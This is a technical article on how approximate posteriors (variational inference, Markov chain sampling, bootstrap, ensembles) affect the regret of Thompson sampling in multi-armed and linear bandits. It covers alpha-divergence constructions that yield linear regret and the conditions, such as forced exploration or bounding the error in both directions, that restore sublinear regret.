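# Regret of Thompson Sampling and Ensemble Sampling with Approximate Posteriors

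## Thompson sampling, regret and why posteriors are approximated

Thompson sampling is a method for repeatedly choosing among actions whose rewards are uncertain. An agent keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses about the rewards. Each round, it draws one hypothesis at random from this distribution, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates the distribution based on the result. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for medical trials, where the aim was to treat patients well while learning which treatment works (*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, 2025). Researchers mostly ignored it for the rest of the century. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces its revival partly to two articles that showed strong results in practice, and lists uses in advertising, recommendation and website testing at companies including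 Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn.

Most mathematical guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that the agent samples from the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by updating the prior on the data with Bayes' rule. When a neural network models the rewards, nobody can compute that distribution, so practitioners sample from an approximation. Some approximations leave the guarantees almost intact, while others cause the agent to repeat the same mistake forever.

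### The bandit problem and two kinds of regret

The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces K arms. In each round t, from 1 to T, she pulls one arm A_t and receives a noisy reward with unknown mean μ(A_t). She doesn't see what the other arms would have paid, so she may have to choose between earning more now and learning more about the arms.

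Regret measures the cost of not knowing. If μ* is the mean of the best arm, the regret over T rounds is

R(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [μ* − μ(A_t)].

The formula compares means, so luck in individual payouts does not count. Frequentist regret fixes the true means and averages only over the noise and the agent's random choices. A frequentist guarantee has to hold for every admissible set of means, so some authors speak of worst-case regret. Bayesian regret also averages over the true means, drawn from the prior. It is the weaker standard, since an agent can do well on average over the prior and still fail badly on a problem that has low probability under the prior.

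The growth rate of regret matters most. An agent that loses 0.01 every round has linear regret. An agent whose total loss is √T after T rounds has sublinear regret, and its average loss per round goes to zero. After 100 rounds, the first agent has lost 1 and the second 10. After 10,000 rounds, both have lost 100. After a million, the first has lost 10,000 and the second 1,000. A short experiment can therefore favour the agent with linear regret, even though its average loss never falls.

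### How the agent draws and updates

Write Π_t for the posterior after the data seen before round t, so that Π_1 is the prior. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It draws one parameter θ̃_t from Π_t.
2. It takes the action that is best under θ̃_t.
3. It observes the reward.
4. It applies Bayes' rule to obtain Π_{t+1}.

The draw is a plausible value for the mean rewards, not a simulated reward. The agent therefore takes each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. The agent has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the highest estimated mean, would stay with the 600-success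 arm and probably never find out whether the third arm is better. An agent that explores uniformly at random would try the third arm only as often as the 400-success arm, which is almost certainly not the best.

With Gaussian rewards, two rounds are easy to follow by hand. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) uses a problem with two arms, with true means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The prior misleadingly centres arm 1 at 0.1 and arm 2 at 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior's precision (one over the variance) is 1/0.5² = 4, and each observed reward adds 1/0.2² = 25. The new mean is the average of the old mean and the reward, weighted by precision. The draws and rewards below are invented.

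In round 1 the agent draws 0.35 for arm 1 and 0.80 for arm 2, so it pulls arm 2 and receives a reward of, say, 0.55. Its mean for arm 2 falls to (4 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.55)/29 ≈ 0.60, and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 1/√29 ≈ 0.19. Its belief about arm 1 does not change. The round adds 0.1 to the regret.

In round 2 the agent draws 0.75 from its wide belief about arm 1 and 0.52 from its belief about arm 2, so it pulls arm 1. It receives 0.64 and updates its mean for arm 1 to (4 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.64)/29 ≈ 0.57. Arm 1 is the better arm, so this round adds no regret. The chance of pulling the better arm rises from 13% in round 1 to 18% in round 2 and 45% in round 3.

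A greedy agent with the same prior would pull arm 2 in round 1. Its estimate for arm 2 would fall towards 0.5, but the agent would keep pulling that arm because 0.5 is still higher than its estimate of 0.1 for arm 1. It would almost certainly lose 0.1 per round for ever. Russo and colleagues also found, in ten thousand simulations of a three-armed problem, that the greedy agent sometimes got stuck on a poor arm. Its average loss per round did not approach zero, while that of Thompson sampling did.

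### Linear rewards

Learning about each arm separately is impractical when there are very many arms. One simulation in the tutorial has a commuter choosing among 184,756 routes to work. She can learn quickly only because routes share roads, so a trip on one route gives her information about others.

The linear bandit is the simplest model with this kind of sharing. Each action is a vector x of d features, and its mean reward is xᵀθ*, where θ* is an unknown parameter vector. The problem with K separate arms is the special case where d = K and the actions are K perpendicular unit vectors. The set of available actions may change from round to round, such as when a website serves different users.

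The agent estimates θ* by ridge regression, that is, least squares with a penalty λ on large parameters. If it took action x_s in round s and received reward r_s, then

V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} x_s x_sᵀ and θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} x_s r_s.

The design matrix V_t shows how thoroughly the agent has explored each direction. The width w_t(x) = √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x) measures the remaining uncertainty about action x. For example, if d = 2, λ = 1 and the agent has played the action (1, 0) ninety-nine times, then V_t is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The width is 0.1 for (1, 0) and still 1 for (0, 1), on which the agent has no data.

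With bounded actions, a bounded θ* and noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, θ* lies with high probability inside the confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ with

(θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t².

The radius β_t grows like √(d log t). For any action x, the estimated reward is then off by at most β_t w_t(x). *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2016) bases its analysis on this ellipsoid and on a second standard fact, that the squared widths of the agent's actions sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/λ), whatever those actions are. The widths therefore sum to at most √(2dT log(1 + T/λ)). Most of the √T rates for linear bandits come from this inequality.

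If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the posterior has a closed form, which *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy, 2026) gives. With noise variance σ² and a prior centred at zero with variance σ²/λ in every direction, the posterior Π_t is Gaussian with mean θ̂_t and covariance σ²V_t⁻¹. It has the same shape as the confidence ellipsoid, and sampling from it takes little computation.

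### Why a constant share of optimistic draws is enough

Let J(θ) be the best mean reward on offer if θ were the truth. The regret of a single round, in which the agent draws θ̃_t and plays x_t, splits into two parts:

[J(θ*) − J(θ̃_t)] + [x_tᵀθ̃_t − x_tᵀθ*].

The second part is a prediction error, the difference between the reward predicted for x_t under the sampled parameter θ̃_t and the true mean reward of x_t. As long as θ̃_t and θ* both lie near θ̂_t, this error is at most a multiple of w_t(x_t), and the sum of these widths grows like √T for any sequence of actions. An agent that keeps repeating one poor action will therefore predict its reward more and more accurately while continuing to incur regret.

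The loss of such an agent sits in the first part, the shortfall of the draw. A draw is optimistic if J(θ̃_t) ≥ J(θ*), meaning that its best action looks at least as good as the true best action really is. An optimistic draw has no shortfall. For the other rounds Abeille and Lazaric found a neat argument. Let τ be the most recent optimistic round. Then

J(θ*) − J(θ̃_t) ≤ J(θ̃_τ) − J(θ̃_t) ≤ x_τᵀ(θ̃_τ − θ̃_t).

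The first step follows from the definition of optimism. The second holds because the action x_τ was best under θ̃_τ but need not be best under θ̃_t. The right-hand side is again at most a multiple of a width, here the width w_τ(x_τ) of the action played in the optimistic round. An optimistic round therefore bounds the shortfall in each pessimistic round until the next optimistic one. If each draw is optimistic with probability p, the average wait for an optimistic round is 1/p rounds, and the total shortfall grows like √T/p. If no draw is ever optimistic, the argument only bounds the loss by a multiple of T.

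The agent must spread its draws widely enough to keep p constant. In the direction of an action x, draws from the Gaussian posterior have a standard deviation of about σw_t(x), but the estimate can be wrong by up to β_t w_t(x) within the ellipsoid, and β_t is of order √d. If the estimate for the best action is too low by that much, a draw has to land about √d standard deviations above the mean to make up for it, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in d.

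The frequentist proofs therefore use a widened posterior. The agent draws θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^{−1/2}η, where η is random noise that exceeds 1 in any given direction with at least a fixed probability. For standard Gaussian noise, that probability is about 0.16 in any dimension. Such draws typically land √d times as far from θ̂_t as the edge of the ellipsoid, which multiplies the regret bound by √d. The argument works for any distribution that spreads far enough in every direction but not too far overall, even if it isn't a Bayesian posterior. This later proved useful for analysing approximations.

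### The rates for exact sampling

For K separate arms, the theory is nearly complete. Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret is at most 14√(KT) for any prior, and that for some priors every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. For frequentist regret, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a bound of order √(KT ln T).

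With linear rewards, Bayesian regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that in general. The proof doesn't require widening the posterior. Given the data, θ* and θ̃_t both follow Π_t, so the shortfall J(θ*) − J(θ̃_t) averages to exactly zero and only the prediction error is left. Recent work has mostly removed side conditions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier proof from finite to infinite sets of actions. Zhu and colleagues showed that a very vague Gaussian prior adds only a one-off burn-in term to the regret bound, whereas in earlier bounds it multiplied the √T term.

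With the posterior widened as above, the frequentist regret bound for linear rewards is of order d^{3/2}√T. The extra √d, compared with a bound of d√T, means that many more rounds are needed before the bound is informative. Suppose d = 100 and regret is at most 1 per round, so that total regret can never exceed T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the d^{3/2}√T bound is 1,000√T, which falls below T only after a million rounds, while a d√T bound does so after 10,000.

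The widening is necessary in the worst case, not merely an artefact of the proofs. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, constructed problems on which the unwidened algorithm has linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in d. In these problems, the assumed prior or noise variance differs from the true one, and the early rounds turn that mismatch into a small bias in every coordinate of the estimate. The agent must then choose between doing nothing, for a reward of zero, and taking an action that points against all those biases at once. With constant probability that action is better, but its estimated reward is around −√d, and the posterior draws change this by only a constant amount. So the agent does nothing, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again. This failure can occur even when the real noise is smaller than the agent assumes.

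Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, proved, however, that Thompson sampling without widening has frequentist regret of order d√T log T when the set of actions is smooth and strongly convex, like a ball. On such a set, a small change in the draw produces a small change in the action, so even pessimistic draws make the agent try slightly different actions and shrink the ellipsoid, and the do-nothing trap cannot arise. Real action sets, such as a finite list of adverts or treatments, are usually not smooth, so this theorem does not cover them.

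Other researchers change the algorithm. Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, replace the random term in each action's score with its absolute value, which makes the scores optimistic on average. They reach the same d^{3/2}√T rate with a much shorter proof. "Feel-good" Thompson sampling tilts the posterior towards parameters that imply high rewards, and *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) proves that it achieves d√T regret with high probability in the linear setting. However, Kitamura and colleagues point out that methods that skew the posterior this way need Markov chain methods to sample from it, even when rewards are linear.

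### Neural networks and substitute posteriors

The linear-Gaussian posterior is easy to work with because its log-density is quadratic in θ, so a mean vector and a covariance matrix describe it completely. Small changes to the model destroy this quadratic form. In the commuting example, Russo and colleagues have to approximate the posterior as soon as the driver reports only whether she liked the route. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, often millions of them, and the predicted reward depends on them through many nonlinear layers. Bayes' rule still defines a posterior, but its density has no closed form, and normalising it would require integrating over all the weights at once. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, give this difficulty as the main reason practitioners use approximate inference.

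The agent then draws from some other distribution, Q_t, in place of Π_t. Four families of methods produce it:

- Variational inference picks, from a simple family such as Gaussians with independent coordinates, the member closest to Π_t by some measure of distance.
- Markov chain sampling starts from a guess and takes many small random steps, for instance uphill on the log-density with added noise, so that in the long run the position is distributed like a draw from Π_t.
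- The bootstrap resamples the past data with replacement, refits the model to the resampled data, and treats the result as a draw.
- Ensembles keep m models fitted to differently perturbed data and pick one of them at random each round.

Much of the appeal of ensembles is computational. The other methods, in their basic form, reprocess all past observations every round, so the work per round keeps growing. An ensemble can update each of its models using only the newest observation, so the work per round depends on the number of models m and not on the round t.

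Approximate methods do well in small tests. On the three-armed problem, Russo and colleagues found that the bootstrap and a Gaussian fitted around the posterior's peak performed much like exact sampling. On the commuting problem with correlated delays, the bootstrap was only marginally worse than a Markov chain method. These problems have well-behaved posteriors and were chosen because exact sampling is possible, which allows a comparison. No such comparison is possible for a neural network, and Huang and colleagues note that variational inference can leave a systematic error that more computation does not remove. With such an error, θ* and θ̃_t no longer share a distribution, and the shortfall that averages to zero under exact sampling can stay positive in every round.

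## How a small constant error can cause linear regret

An approximation can stay close to the exact posterior in every round and still add a constant amount to the agent's regret each round, indefinitely. Phan and colleagues proved this with two constructions. In one, the agent keeps returning to an arm that its own data show to be worse, and in the other, it never tries the better arm. Which of these can happen depends on the measure of closeness.

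### The α-divergence

Phan and colleagues measure the error with the α-divergence, a family of distances between probability distributions. If the posterior Π has density π and the approximation Q has density q, then

D_α(Π, Q) = [1 − ∫ π(θ)^α q(θ)^{1−α} dθ] / [α(1 − α)].

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula reads 0/0, so one takes the limit. Both limits are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which average the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

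- As α → 1, D_α tends to KL(Π, Q) = ∫ π log(π/q), an average over the posterior.
- As α → 0, D_α tends to KL(Q, Π) = ∫ q log(q/π), an average over the approximation.

KL(Π, Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to any region where the posterior Π has positive probability. It hardly changes if Q puts extra probability where the posterior has almost none, because such regions carry little weight in an average over Π. KL(Q, Π) stays small when Q leaves out a region that is unlikely under the posterior, but it grows without limit if Q keeps a fixed probability on a region whose posterior probability goes to zero.

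Minka (2005) showed in *Divergence measures and message passing* how α affects the fit of a single Gaussian to a posterior with two equal, well-separated peaks. Minimising D_α with α ≥ 1 stretches the Gaussian across both peaks, while α ≤ 0 fits it to only one. Variational inference usually minimises the α = 0 divergence, so it tends to underestimate the variance. Expectation propagation, another common method, minimises the α = 1 divergence.

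In a two-armed bandit, regret depends only on how often the draw favours each arm. Two errors show the difference. In the first, the posterior gives an arm a 10% chance of being the best, but the approximation never picks it. In the second, the posterior gives an arm a one-in-a-million chance of being the best, but the approximation picks it 10% of the time. If the approximation otherwise matches the posterior, the divergences are as follows.

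| Divergence | Never picks an arm with a 10% chance | Picks a one-in-a-million arm 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, KL(Q, Π) | 0.105 | 1.06, and rising without limit as the chance shrinks |
| α = 1/2 | 0.205 | 0.204 |
| α = 1, KL(Π, Q) | infinite | 0.105 |

A small divergence at α = 1 therefore rules out the first error but not the second, and at α = 0 the reverse is true. For α strictly between 0 and 1, both errors are possible.

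### Over-exploration: returning to an arm known to be worse

For any α above 0, Phan and colleagues turn the second error into linear regret. Let arm 1 be better than arm 2 by a gap Δ, and let p_t be the posterior probability that arm 1 is the best. The prior must give arm 2 some chance of being the best, so p_t never quite reaches 1. Write m = (m_1, m_2) for the mean rewards and fix a number r > 1. The approximation has density

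q_t(m) = π_t(m)/r where m_1 > m_2, and

q_t(m) = π_t(m) × (1 − p_t/r)/(1 − p_t) elsewhere.

Q_t moves a fixed share, 1 − 1/r, of the probability in the region where arm 1 is best to the region where arm 2 is best. The shape of the posterior within each region stays the same.

Because the density ratio is constant in each region, the divergence at α = 1 is easy to compute:

KL(Π_t, Q_t) = p_t log r + (1 − p_t) log[(1 − p_t)/(1 − p_t/r)] ≤ log r.

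The inequality holds because the second term is never positive. To keep the error within a tolerance ε, it is enough to set r = e^ε. The agent then picks arm 1 with probability p_t/r, which is at most e^{−ε}, so it picks arm 2 with probability at least 1 − e^{−ε}. Each pull of arm 2 costs Δ, so the expected loss per round is at least

Δ(1 − e^{−ε}).

With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the regret per round is 0.1 × 0.095 = 0.0095. The total regret is about 95 after 10,000 rounds and about 9,500 after a million.

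More data can't reduce this loss, because the error arises when the agent samples from its posterior, which it does every round. The agent pulls both arms regularly, so the posterior itself correctly settles on arm 1. Once p_t reaches 0.999, exact Thompson sampling would pull arm 2 once in a thousand rounds, but this agent still pulls it about 96 times. Even if the agent used the faulty draws in only a tenth of the rounds and pulled arm 1 in the rest, its regret would still be linear, at about 0.00095 per round.

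For other positive values of α, the same construction gives a loss per round of at least Δ[1 − (1 − εα(1 − α))^{1/(1−α)}]. With the same Δ and ε, this bound is about 0.005 at α = 1/2 and 0.017 at α = 2. The loss possible under a tolerance of 0.1 therefore depends on α, so a reported error is hard to interpret without α.

This construction changes the joint distribution of the two means, but in practice an agent with independent arms usually approximates its belief about each arm separately. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) shows that regret can be linear in that case too. It gives each of two arms an independent uniform prior and requires KL(Π, Q) to be small for each arm on its own. The approximation leaves the belief about the worse arm unchanged. For the better arm, it divides the density above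 a threshold b_t by r and scales up the density below it, so that a draw lands below b_t with probability at least 1 − 1/r. If b_t is the median of the belief about the worse arm, the agent chooses that arm with probability at least (1 − 1/r)/2 in every round. In simulations with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, regret grew linearly from the start, and faster for larger r.

Approximate Thompson sampling can also have linear regret when rewards are linear. Huang and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper on linear bandits that, for any α > 0 and any tolerance, there is a linear bandit on which this happens.

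### Under-exploration: never trying the better arm

For α below 1, Phan and colleagues use the opposite error. The approximation Q_t is now the posterior conditioned on the wrong arm being the best:

q_t(m) = π_t(m)/(1 − p_t) where m_2 > m_1, and zero elsewhere.

Arm 2 has the highest value in every draw, so the agent pulls it every round and loses the gap Δ each time. With Δ = 0.1, the regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000.

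At α = 0 the divergence is KL(Q_t, Π_t) = log[1/(1 − p_t)], which is small only while the posterior probability of arm 2 is high. If data brought that probability down to 0.001, always picking arm 2 would give a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. A bound on KL(Q_t, Π_t) therefore forces the approximation to follow the posterior once the posterior concentrates on the right arm. The construction avoids this by keeping the posterior from ever concentrating on that arm.

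It does so with a particular prior. Treat the two means as random variables M_1 and M_2, and suppose that M_2 and the difference D = M_1 − M_2 are independent. The agent only ever sees rewards from arm 2, and three steps show that these rewards cannot change its belief about which arm is better:

1. The rewards from arm 2 depend only on M_2. If the agent knew M_2, they would tell it nothing more about M_1, and so nothing about D.
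2. Since D is independent of M_2, learning about M_2 tells the agent nothing about D either.
3. The posterior for D therefore equals the prior for D, and the probability that D < 0, meaning that arm 2 is better, never moves.

A farmer choosing between two varieties of wheat could have a prior like this. She doesn't know how good her field is, but she believes that the difference in yield between the varieties is the same in any field. A seed catalogue has wrongly persuaded her that variety 2 is better with probability 90%. If she plants only variety 2 and the harvest is poor, she concludes that the field is poor and lowers her estimate for variety 1 by the same amount, so even after a hundred harvests she will still believe with probability 90% that variety 2 is better.

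With 90% of the prior on the wrong arm, KL(Q_t, Π_t) stays at log(1/0.9), about 0.105, forever. Exact Thompson sampling with the same prior would pull arm 1 in the first round with probability 10%, and would probably try it within a couple of dozen rounds. The rewards from arm 1 would then begin to correct the belief. The approximation removes the draws that lead to pulling arm 1, so it never observes those rewards.

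The independence condition keeps the posterior probability exactly constant, but the agent can also get stuck on the worse arm without it. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, the arms have independent priors. If the agent pulls only arm 2, whose true mean is 0.5, the probability it assigns to arm 2 being better falls from 0.87 but settles at about 0.79, and KL(Q_t, Π_t) settles at about 0.24. With other priors, the agent can learn from arm 2's rewards alone that arm 2 is worse. For instance, if it were certain from the start that arm 1 had a mean of at least 0.55, it would not stay stuck.

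This theorem is weaker than the one for over-exploration, which holds for any positive tolerance and any prior that gives the worse arm some chance of being best. Here the tolerance has to be large enough for the given prior. If the prior gives each arm an equal chance of being best, ignoring the better arm produces an error of log 2, or about 0.69, so a tolerance of 0.1 would rule out the construction. Phan and colleagues suspect that regret may be sublinear when the error is below the threshold for a given prior, but they did not prove it. They also point out that the threshold is impossible to calculate for more complicated priors.

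Extra exploration also affects the two failures differently. A few random pulls of arm 1 would fix the under-exploration failure, because they would update the posterior, and a bounded KL(Q_t, Π_t) would force the approximation to change with it. They would not help the over-exploring agent, because its posterior is already right.

Both results extend to Bayesian regret, as long as the prior gives each arm some chance of being the best. With the 90% prior, the agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret in 90% of problems. In the other 10%, it incurs regret equal to the full gap every round, so its average regret over the prior is still linear.

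### A simulation with draws that are too wide or too narrow

Phan and colleagues also simulated much simpler errors on the same Gaussian problem, with true means of 0.6 and 0.5. One agent sampled from the exact posterior. A second used an over-dispersed approximation, with the posterior's standard deviation multiplied by 4.5, and a third used an under-dispersed one, with the standard deviation multiplied by 0.3. The divergence between Gaussians with the same mean and proportional covariances depends only on the scaling factor and the number of dimensions, so the error stayed constant as the data accumulated. KL(Π, Q) was about 2 for the over-dispersed approximation, and KL(Q, Π) was about 1.5 for the under-dispersed one.

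Across 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each, both approximations had higher average regret than exact sampling. The wide sampler pulled arm 2 more often than exact sampling did, although its posterior ended up mostly in the region where arm 1 is better. The narrow sampler pulled arm 2 most of the time, and its posterior still covered parts of both regions after 100 rounds.

Phan and colleagues also let one sampler gather the data for the posterior and another choose the actions whose regret they counted. The wide sampler's regret barely changed when it used a posterior built by exact Thompson sampling, and exact sampling did as well as usual with a posterior built by the wide sampler. The wide sampler therefore collects adequate data but chooses actions poorly. The narrow sampler did much better with a posterior built by exact sampling, while exact sampling did about as badly as the narrow sampler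 when it used the narrow sampler's data. This means the narrow sampler does badly mainly because it fails to collect the data it needs.

The simulation illustrates the two directions of error, but it is not evidence of linear regret. A hundred rounds are too few to distinguish linear growth from slower growth, and later theory suggests that neither sampler has linear regret.

The wide sampler's regret can be estimated from a theorem in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026). Yan and Zhong widened the draws on purpose, to make ordinary confidence intervals valid after a bandit experiment. They proved that if the variance of the draws is multiplied by a factor s, regret still grows only logarithmically in T, with a bound about s times as large as usual. The theorem covers factors that grow with T, however slowly, so applying it to a fixed factor gives only a rough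 estimate. By that estimate, the agent pulls a worse arm about 2s log(T/s)/Δ² times, where Δ is in units of the noise's standard deviation. Here s = 4.5² ≈ 20 and Δ = 0.5. The wide sampler would lose about 100 over 10,000 rounds, close to the loss of the over-exploring construction with ε = 0.1. Over a million rounds it would lose about 175, while the construction loses about 9,500.

The narrow sampler does worse. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by 0.3 has the same effect as running exact Thompson sampling with prior and noise variances that are 9% of their correct values. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms that assume too little noise. If the assumed variance is a fraction f of the true one, the expected number of pulls of the worse arm in a two-armed Gaussian problem grows roughly as T^{1−f}. With f = 0.09, regret grows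 roughly as T^{0.91}, which is barely sublinear. The agent would need about 2,200 times as many rounds to halve its average regret per round.

Fan and Glynn also found that such large losses typically arise when the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls and the algorithm then hardly ever returns to it. A narrow sampling distribution makes this more likely, because the algorithm tries the arm again only if a draw lands far above the arm's low estimate.

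### Why the size of the divergence is a poor guide

The wide Gaussian sampler has a KL(Π, Q) of about 2, twenty times that of the over-exploring construction with ε = 0.1, yet its regret grows far more slowly. Likewise, the narrow sampler has a KL(Q, Π) about fourteen times that of the under-exploring construction. Where the error lies matters more than its size. The spread of the Gaussian approximations shrinks in proportion to that of the posterior, so their samples concentrate around the true values as the agent tries both arms, whereas the constructions keep a fixed amount of probability on the wrong arm, however much evidence the agent has or could have collected.

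A small divergence therefore does not guarantee low regret, but low regret remains possible, as Phan and colleagues stress. Their theorems show that some approximation within the tolerance fails, not that every one does. Huang and colleagues likewise described their 2022 examples as worst cases rather than average ones, and in their 2024 paper they cautioned that methods with only one bounded divergence may still work well in practice.

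Still, the worst case can occur even when the approximation doesn't depend on which arm is best. The over-exploring construction always shifts probability from arm 1 to arm 2, which does no harm when arm 2 is better but causes linear regret whenever arm 1 is. An inference method with a persistent bias towards one action could fail in the same way, and a reported divergence below 0.1 would not reveal the bias.

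The constructions depend on two conditions that a stronger guarantee can remove. First, each keeps the divergence small in only one direction. KL(Q_t, Π_t) grows without limit in the over-exploring case, and KL(Π_t, Q_t) is infinite in the under-exploring one, so a bound on both directions at once would exclude them. Second, each relies on a tolerance that stays constant as the data accumulate, whereas some Markov chain methods can shrink their error over time. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) develops such a method and cites the results of Phan and colleagues as the reason that controlling the error is essential.

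## Two conditions that keep regret sublinear

Regret can stay sublinear despite a persistent approximation error in two cases. In the first, KL(Q_t, Π_t) stays bounded and the agent occasionally takes random actions. In the second, the approximation stays within a bounded distance of the posterior in both directions, so the agent doesn't need random actions.

### Forced exploration

Phan and colleagues proved a guarantee for a small change to Thompson sampling. In round t, the agent takes a uniformly random arm with probability u_t. Otherwise it draws from Q_t and takes the arm that is best under the draw. The theorem has three conditions:

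- For some α ≤ 0, the divergence D_α(Π_t, Q_t) stays below a constant ε.
- The exploration probability u_t tends to zero.
- The sum of all the u_t is infinite.

Regret is then sublinear for any number of arms and any ε, however large. Setting u_t = 1/t satisfies the last two conditions and leads to about 10 random actions in 10,000 rounds and 14 in a million. A constant 5% does not satisfy both, and the random actions alone would add a fixed amount of regret per round. Setting u_t = 1/t² also fails, because it gives fewer than two random actions on average, no matter how long the agent runs.

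The proof relies on a lemma that Daniel Russo published in 2016. The lemma concerns the sum, over all rounds, of the probability that the agent picks a given arm. If this sum is infinite for every arm, the posterior probability assigned to the best arm tends to 1. If the sum is finite for some arm, the posterior probability that this arm is best stays positive. The agent therefore has to keep trying every arm indefinitely, and the third condition ensures that it does.

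The bounded divergence then forces the approximation to follow the posterior. Suppose there are two arms, the posterior gives the worse one a probability δ of being the best, and the approximation picks it with probability q. At α = 0,

ε ≥ KL(Q_t, Π_t) ≥ q log(1/δ) − log 2, so q ≤ (ε + log 2)/log(1/δ).

For any ε, q goes to zero as δ goes to zero. No such bound on q exists for α above 0, so random actions can't make the over-exploring agent's regret sublinear.

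The lemma holds for independent Gaussian priors with Gaussian noise, and for priors on a bounded range whose density is bounded above and away from zero. Neither case includes the prior in the wheat example, so the theorem as stated does not cover the kind of prior for which Phan and colleagues proved linear regret from under-exploration. The theorem extends easily to any Gaussian prior with an invertible covariance matrix, because the data eventually outweigh such a prior if the agent keeps trying every arm, and the rest of the proof does not depend on the prior.

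A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives no rate. With ε = 3, an approximation may put all its probability on the worse arm as long as the posterior gives that arm at least a 5% chance of being the best. In the two-armed problem with means of 0.6 and 0.5, it takes about 11 pulls of the better arm to bring that chance below 5%, even if the prior is neutral and the agent already knows the other arm's mean. With u_t = 1/t, the agent would need about two billion rounds to make 11 random pulls of the better arm. With u_t = 1/√t, it would need about 140 rounds, but its random pulls of the worse arm would add about 10 to its regret over 10,000 rounds and 100 over a million. The theorem allows both schedules, and an agent that cannot compute its posterior has no obvious way to know how much exploration it needs.

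### Which methods the random actions helped

Phan and colleagues tested forced exploration on the same two-armed problem, in runs of 100 rounds with u_t = 1/t, which gives about five random actions per run. The forced exploration lowered regret for the sampler whose draws were too narrow and for an ensemble of two models, but not for the sampler whose draws were too wide, because that sampler already collects adequate data.

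They then simulated a 50-armed problem over 3,000 rounds, with means drawn from a correlated Gaussian prior and noise of variance 1. The agent chose a random action with probability 50/t in round t, so the first 50 rounds were entirely random and it took about 250 random actions in all, or five per arm. The random actions lowered the regret of both methods tested, mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of five models. Both also did much better when exact Thompson sampling gathered their data, which suggests that they had been exploring too little.

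Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent. Phan and colleagues write that it minimises KL(Π_t, Q_t), the α = 1 divergence, which would put it outside their theorem. The formula they used in the simulation shows that the direction is a slip. If the posterior has covariance Σ, they set the variance of arm i to s_i = 1/(Σ⁻¹)_ii. Leaving out terms without s_i, the two divergences are

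KL(Q, Π) = ½[s_i (Σ⁻¹)_ii − log s_i] and KL(Π, Q) = ½[Σ_ii/s_i + log s_i].

The α = 0 divergence is smallest at s_i = 1/(Σ⁻¹)_ii, the value used in the simulation, while the other divergence is smallest at s_i = Σ_ii, the true variance of the arm. The simulation therefore minimised the α = 0 divergence, which the theorem covers. This divergence also stays bounded, because each pull adds to a diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹, which can only reduce the divergence.

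The formula also explains why the method explored too little. The value 1/(Σ⁻¹)_ii is the variance that would remain in one arm's mean if the agent knew the other 49 means. Phan and colleagues built the prior covariance as AᵀA/50, where A is a 50 × 50 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. Under such a prior, the other 49 means almost determine the remaining one, so before any data the approximation gives an arm a variance of roughly 0.002 on average, compared with about 0.33 under the prior.

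For ensembles, the theorem requires many more models than the simulation used. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) bounds KL(Q_t, Π_t) for the distribution over arms when the number of models grows like log T. Its regret bound for an ensemble of that size still contains a term linear in T, which Phan and colleagues remove with forced exploration. With 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, the KL bound requires about 1,700 models to guarantee a divergence below 1 with 99% probability in a given round. The theorem therefore does not explain the improvement with five models in the simulation. The KL bound is also hard to prove, because an ensemble's choices determine the data that its models learn from.

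### Bounding the error in both directions

Forced exploration costs some reward, and random actions can be dangerous where mistakes do lasting harm. A stronger condition on the approximation makes them unnecessary. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error*, introduced it for K separate arms, and Huang and colleagues extended it to linear bandits in 2024. It requires two bounds in every round, one with some α₁ > 1 and one with some α₂ < 0:

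D_{α₁}(Π_t, Q_t) ≤ ε and D_{α₂}(Π_t, Q_t) ≤ ε.

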